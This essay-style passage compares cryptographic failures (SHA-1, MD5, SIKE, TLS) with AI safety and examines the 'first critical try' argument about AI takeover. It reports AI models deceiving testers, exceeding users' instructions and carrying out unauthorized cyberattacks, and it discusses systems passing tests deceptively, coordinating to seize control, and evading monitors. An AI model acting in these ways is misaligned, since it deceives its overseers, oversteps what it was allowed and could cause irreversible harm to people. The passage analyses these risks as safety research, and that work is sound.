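The closest counterpart to a long key may be a limit on capability. Developers could use only models that are well short of being able to cause irreversible harm. Keeping this margin means giving up some of the usefulness that developers build models for, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to cause such harm.

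Errors in the evidence matter more when a safety margin is hard to add. If a new attack makes a cipher a thousand times easier to break, the cipher has lost about ten bits of security, and a slightly longer key can often restore them. An AI developer who learns that sabotage is a thousand times more likely than expected has no comparable adjustment.

### The retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 became a US standard in 1995. Its hashes have 160 bits, so a plain search for a collision takes about 2^80 computations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. Nobody could run the attack at the time, but it gave users a warning.

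The standards agency, NIST, already had a replacement for SHA-1, the SHA-2 family. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and required SHA-2 for them after 2010. In 2012 and 2015 it was still telling agencies to stop (NIST, 2022).

Meanwhile the attack became cheaper. Stevens and colleagues report Schneier's estimate that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. After a successful attack on SHA-1's core component, researchers lowered the estimate to between $75,000 and $120,000. An industry group then dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates, which browsers use to check a website's identity. According to SecurityWeek, certificate issuers stopped using SHA-1 on 1 January 2017.

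The first public collision appeared weeks later. Stevens and colleagues made two PDF files that show different content but have the same SHA-1 hash. The files begin identically, then differ slightly in two blocks. The first block leaves a small difference in the function's internal state, and the second cancels it. The rest of the two files is identical, so their hashes stay equal. The few differing bytes make a PDF viewer read the image data differently. The computation took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time.

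Users of website certificates had therefore stopped using SHA-1 just in time, but it still protected software signatures and up to 10% of credit card payment systems. NIST plans to end the remaining uses of SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, more than 25 years after Wang's attack.

The software industry had responded less well to an earlier warning, continuing to use MD5 after Wang's team demonstrated collisions for it in 2004. In 2008 researchers used collisions to forge the credentials of a certificate issuer, which in principle allowed them to impersonate any secure website. An attack can also come with almost no warning, as happened with SIKE.

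### Hybrids and replaceable schemes

People can replace a scheme quickly only if their systems allow it. The first widely used version of the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, supported a small, fixed set of algorithms, including SHA-1. Its designers had to revise the specification, and the next version lets each function use one of several algorithms.

A hybrid protects users who don't know which scheme will fail. Two parties agree on one secret using elliptic curves and on another using the lattice scheme ML-KEM, then hash both secrets together to get the key. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets can't compute the key. If users had combined SIKE with a sound scheme in this way, their keys would have stayed secret when SIKE was broken. The two schemes should rely on different mathematics, as CIRG advises, because otherwise one idea can break both.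 For example, RSA and elliptic curves would make a poor hybrid against a quantum computer, which could break both.

Neither method protects messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for x years, the hospital needs y years to change its encryption, and a practical attack arrives in z years. The last records sent under the old scheme must stay secret until year x + y, so the attack exposes them too early if

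z < x + y.

If records must stay secret for 30 years (x = 30) and their encryption will be broken in 20 (z = 20), a hospital that switches to a new scheme today still can't protect the records it sent yesterday. Signatures are less of a problem, since readers can refuse new signatures made with the old scheme. So cryptography also has failures that nobody can correct, although each one exposes only what somebody recorded.

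Developers can switch off an AI model much faster than the world could drop SHA-1, as long as they control every copy. Finding a different kind of replacement is harder, because a new model usually comes from similar data and training methods. It may therefore share the old one's faults, much as a larger version of SIKE shared the flaw of the smaller one. Switching a model off also can't undo what it has already done.

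### Finding flaws before release

TLS is the protocol that browsers use to connect securely to websites. Its designers used to release a version first and repair it after researchers found attacks. Some of the flaws were simple, such as the one behind the 2012 attack CRIME. TLS could compress data before encrypting it, and repeated text compresses well. An attacker who could insert text into a user's requests would guess part of a secret login code. A correct guess repeated text already in the request, so the encrypted message became shorter. The fix was to turn compression off.

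*An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* describes many attacks on the protocol after the release of TLS 1.2 in 2008, some of them increasingly practical. Some systems can't install new patches every month or two, so Gutmann (2016) proposed a stable version for them in *TLS 1.2 Update for Long-term Support*.

For TLS 1.3, the working group published drafts for researchers to attack before the protocol was deployed. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, call this "analysis-prior-to-deployment" and contrast it with the reactive process behind every earlier version. O'Donoghue (2016) describes a workshop in February 2016 that brought researchers together to look for flaws before publication. Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool to examine a login feature the group planned to add. They found that an attacker could have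 impersonated a user, and they reported this while the design could still change.

Researchers can attack a draft of TLS without harming anyone, because it is a document. AI companies also test their models before release, but a model has to run to be tested, and it can do damage while it runs. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the model was more dangerous inside the company than it would have been in public use.

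### The first-critical-try argument

Such incidents worry people partly because a similar failure by a far more capable system might be the last. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have long argued that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will at some point build an AI system that could take control from humanity if it tried.
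2. From then on, people are safe only if the system chooses not to try.
3. If it did try, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Experience with weaker systems won't give developers good reason to be confident about this choice.
5. Without such reason, the chance that the system chooses badly is too high to accept.

Premises 2 and 3 largely follow from what premise 1 means by taking control. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that they are not alarming by themselves. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would also have no chance to learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but has excellent reasons to think the water is safe. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning enough from tests where less was at stake.

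Premise 1 is open to challenge. No human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, and Carlsmith thinks society should try to keep each individual AI system in the same position. But people may need other powerful AI systems to hold each one in check, and those systems might then be able to take control together. A hybrid of two ciphers doesn't have this weakness, because ciphers can't cooperate. People could try to prevent AI systems from coordinating, for example by monitoring their communications, but Carlsmith expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

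AI systems might take control without agreeing to act together. A war could make seizing power more attractive to many systems at once, or one system's attempt could encourage others to join. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to stop each one and recover.

Developers may not know when the first critical try is happening, and others may follow it. If each of ten successive systems has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

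### Warnings from weaker systems

Most replies to the argument concern premise 4. Developers will test and use many weaker systems first, and can learn from those that misbehave. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* distinguishes the first critical try from the first attempt at an alignment method, and observes that engineers don't need to build the same bridge 100 times. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that catching and correcting misaligned models be a top priority, which may be possible even if nobody can solve alignment in general.

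OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, confirmed on 28 September 2026, is a good example of what these replies describe. The company had planned to release the model in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. A week earlier, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions.

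In this case the tests found a fault, and OpenAI acted on it at a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He gives OpenAI credit but thinks it reckless to leave such decisions to companies under commercial pressure. Testing also did not prevent the release of every troubling model. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

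OpenAI intends to build later versions on the same base model while working on the faults that led it to withhold this one. This is more like repairing a weakened cipher than switching to a new one. The repair may well work if the deception came from the later stages of training, but, like training against a monitor, it may only hide the fault.

### Why the warnings may not carry over

Proponents of the first-critical-try argument can accept all of this and still doubt that it helps with far more capable systems. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that it could in principle have passed by behaving well. A system that understood its tests better, and had a reason to pass them, might pass them and give no warning. Carlsmith considers this possibility particularly important. An AI system might work against attempts to learn its motives, a problem that the engineers who tested the landing craft did not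 have with the Moon's gravity.

Developers who rely on withholding a release also assume that the danger begins with the release. The Hugging Face attack shows that it can begin earlier, during training or internal testing. For a system that could take control, the critical try might come the first time its developers run it, when nobody outside the company knows it exists. A monitor built to catch such a system would also have to work the first time.

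The number of earlier tries matters less than how closely their failures resemble the critical one. Suppose developers build five weaker models, and each has an independent 50% chance of revealing a certain flaw. The chance that they get no warning is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But if the flaw appears only in systems that could succeed in taking control, even fifty weaker models would give no warning. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* raises the same doubt about whether non-critical tries supply enough data. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

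Developers can gather some evidence about this now. Before testing a new model, they could write down the faults they expect from their experience with older ones, then count how many serious faults they failed to predict. A good record over several generations would make premise 4 less plausible but could not refute it, because no weaker model would have faced the opportunity to take control.
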